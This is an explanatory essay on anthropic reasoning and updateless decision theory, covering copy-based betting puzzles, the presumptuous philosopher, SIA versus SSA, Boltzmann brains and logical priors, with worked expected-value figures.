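The conflict remains even if the copies have no interests of their own. Suppose they care only about paperclips, and agreeing creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. Agreeing is worth −1 paperclip before they wake and 0.6 after they see green. The conflict also arises without copying. A reader called Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 people who draw marbles from one of two buckets. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. The digit decides which bucket they use, and everyone with a green marble has to agree. The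 figures stay the same. Here a credence of 0.9 after drawing green is hard to dispute, so people can sometimes learn about a digit of pi by looking at something. It is still disputed whether finding oneself with a certain eye colour is like drawing a marble.

If the credence is right, the mistake must lie in the calculation that follows it. As in the calculator bet, a copy that multiplies by 0.9 and also treats the whole group's payoff as its own counts its evidence twice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of responsibility, which is 1/18 if the digit is 1 and 1/2 if it is 0. Agreeing is then worth

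0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2,

and the copies refuse. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, but it does give the right answer here.

Changing who is asked also removes the conflict. Suppose Yudkowsky picks one of the 20 copies at random and asks it only if it is in a green room. Before anyone wakes, the expected value of agreeing is now 0.5 × 18/20 × $12 − 0.5 × 2/20 × $52 = $2.80, so the agent and the copy both want to accept. The conflict also disappears if every copy in a green room makes a separate bet, winning $1 if the digit is 1 and losing $3 if it is 0. Each copy values its bet at $0.60, and the expected total from betting is $6 before anyone wakes.

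*SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes a more extreme version with a million people who all want to save the world. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, it asks everyone to choose H or T, and saves the world if they all choose H. On tails, it asks one random person, and saves the world if that person chooses T. Someone who is asked should think heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails, because a given person is a million times as likely to be asked on heads. But if everyone acts on that belief and chooses H, the world has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, compared with 999 in 1,000 if everyone chooses T.

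Yudkowsky also saw a problem with never updating on which observer you are. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations of matter will occasionally produce a brain with any given experience, including yours. Most such brains, known as Boltzmann brains after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, have chaotic experiences. You can infer that you probably aren't one because your orderly experience would then be a remarkable fluke. But an agent that never updates on which observer it is can't use this inference, which is the same kind of reasoning as the copy's inference from the green room. One reader replied that an agent using UDT doesn't have to decide what it is, because it chooses for every brain that runs its algorithm, and nearly all the good it can do is in the worlds where it isn't a fluctuation. This reply addresses what the agent should do, but Yudkowsky also wanted to know what it should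 expect to see next.

### Beliefs or preferences

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment shows the same division between belief and action. Physicists have narrowed the options to two theories. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion, and the evidence is otherwise balanced. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since T2 is already a trillion times more likely. If the experiment favoured T1, with a one in a million chance of being wrong, the philosopher would still think T2 about a million times more likely.

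Wei Dai restated the presumptuous philosopher problem as a choice. The experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. An agent using UDT doesn't update on its own existence, so it gives each theory a probability of 1/2. But it makes the decision a trillion times as often if T2 is true, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars in T2 for every life lost in T1. If the agent adds up benefits across people and values a life at less than a trillion dollars, it skips the experiment, as the philosopher advised. If it cares about the average result per person in a world, it compares $1 with a life and runs the experiment.

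The dispute over SIA has become one about how much to care about people in large worlds. Wei Dai considered three responses. People can adjust their values to fit firm views about the probabilities, for example by giving each person less weight in some worlds, or adjust the probabilities to fit firm moral views. They can also reject the link between probabilities and values. Neal would presumably reject it, since he complains that a choice of reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts.

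Beliefs do not translate exactly into preferences. *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* also uses policies rather than updated beliefs, and a commenter pointed out that an agent using SUDT would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if it cared only about the world it found itself in. In reply, the author agreed that such an agent behaves as if it had updated. But when an agent's choice determines whether it exists, the result also depends on the value it assigns to outcomes in which it doesn't exist, and ordinary updating has no equivalent of that value.

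Wei Dai devised UDT partly to understand anthropic reasoning, but a critic complained that it "mostly pushes the problem under the rug." The critic argued that some anthropic questions must have factual answers, because someone who goes through many copying experiments will see a given result a certain fraction of the time, and the fraction they should expect can't depend on their values.

Wei Dai replied with an example. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a man, and all three guess whether they are the original. For each correct guess, the experimenter makes a further copy of the guesser and gives it cake. At the end of the round, the experimenter destroys everyone except the original. After many rounds, the survivor remembers having been the original every time, yet guessing "copy" would have produced twice as much cake as guessing "original". The critic objected that destroying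 observers distorts the frequency, and that only a third of everyone who learns the answer are originals. Each of them has a definite fraction, but they disagree about whose memories to count, so the problem they started with remains.

Neal distinguishes two versions of the presumptuous philosopher example. When the rival theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it, he thinks the philosopher is right. When they disagree about the size, he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion. The answer also depends on which theories are being compared. Suppose there are infinitely many, and the nth has a prior probability of 2^−n and predicts 10^(12n) observers. SIA weights each theory by the product of these two numbers. The weights grow without limit and can't be rescaled to add up to 1, so SIA gives no usable answer.

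A mathematical version of the problem makes the opposite rule look presumptuous. In this version, physicists know all the laws of nature, but only a hard calculation will show whether the universe ends after a trillion years or lasts another trillion trillion years without life. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from all the places in space and time would find it a trillion times more surprising to be in an inhabited place if the universe were the longer one, because it has a trillion times as many places. They will therefore be almost certain that the universe ends early, and will call the calculation a waste of money. This seems wrong, because our observations would be the same either way, which is a good reason to leave the credence at 1/2. SIA leaves it there, because both universes contain the same number of observers.

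### One ticket at several prices

*SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* specifies a problem by listing the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which an agent must choose, the actions available in each, the outcome of each policy in each world, and the value of each outcome. Most anthropic puzzles leave some of these out.

This example shows how much each omission can matter. Suppose one person exists if a remote digit is odd and two identical people exist if it is even. Each can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes a similar version of Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss determines whether one copy or two are created in identical rooms. If they all want the largest total winnings, buying at price x has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. Each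 of the other rows in the table changes the statement in one or two ways.

| What the statement says | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Everyone can buy, and all want the largest total | 67 cents |
| They want the largest average per existing person | 50 cents |
| They want the largest average, and a quantum measurement with two real branches replaces the digit | 67 cents |
| They want the largest total, but only one person in each case can buy | 50 cents |
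| They want the largest total, and two people exist in both cases | 50 cents |

The kind of coin makes no difference to people who want the largest total. It matters to those who want the largest average because the average covers three people at once if both branches are real. Buyers can work out all of these prices without choosing between SIA and SSA. Whoever sets the problem has to specify the kind of coin, who exists in each case, who can buy, and how to add up the payoffs. They must also specify which logical facts the buyers count as known when they set the prior, and this is much harder.

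### What more detail can't settle

Suppose the second person exists, and the ticket pays, only if a certain number near 10^100 is prime. If the prior probability that it is prime is p, a buyer who cares about the total should pay at most 2p/(1 + p) dollars. This price depends on how many tests count as part of the prior, as in Demski's mugging over such a number. It is 0.9 cents before any testing and 3.2 cents once the buyers have ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors. After a complete test, the ticket is worth either $1 or nothing.

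The statement of the problem already names the number, which settles whether it is prime. Telling the buyers more about who exists or who gets paid won't help them set a prior. For a physical coin, the statement can fix a prior by giving the chance of heads and describing what the buyers have seen. For the number, no accepted theory of logical learning determines what the prior should be. A puzzle's author can stipulate that p is 1/2, as in puzzles about digits of pi, but an agent that meets the problem outside a puzzle is not given a value for p.

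SIA has a related difficulty. Under SIA, people should reason as if drawn from all possible observers. While the digit is unknown, "possible" can have Hacking's sense, which covers any observer a person hasn't yet ruled out. If someone with blue eyes then proves that the digit is odd, they learn that the other 10^10 people could never have existed. This raises the same question as counterlogical mugging, which is whether a policy should still take them into account.

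The rule in *Anthropic probabilities a different approach* is affected too, because it depends on which situations Beauty can't tell apart from her own, and that changes as she thinks. If she learned that the mathematical question that determines how often she wakes was unlike any other, the rule could move her credence from 1/3 towards 1/2, even though she would still have no idea what the answer was.

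One contributor to *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* says that an agent can either evaluate whole policies from a prior, without anthropic credences, or reason from its present position, using them. In the contributor's example, an agent sees a large pile of money that a predictor makes available only to agents that would take most of it and leave the rest. An agent choosing a policy in advance can easily see that this is the best one. An agent already looking at the pile needs some reason to think that it can't get all the money by trying to take it all. One such reason is the chance that it is inside the predictor's simulation, which is an anthropic credence.

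One contributor once hoped that evaluating policies without updating would be enough, but came to favour counting observers because a good form of logical updatelessness had proved so hard to find. Another contributor objects that even perfect coordination among copies wouldn't tell an agent how much to value a copy that a coin toss might create. Stating the agent's values in the problem can answer that objection, but the agent still needs a prior over mathematics before it can evaluate policies or count observers.
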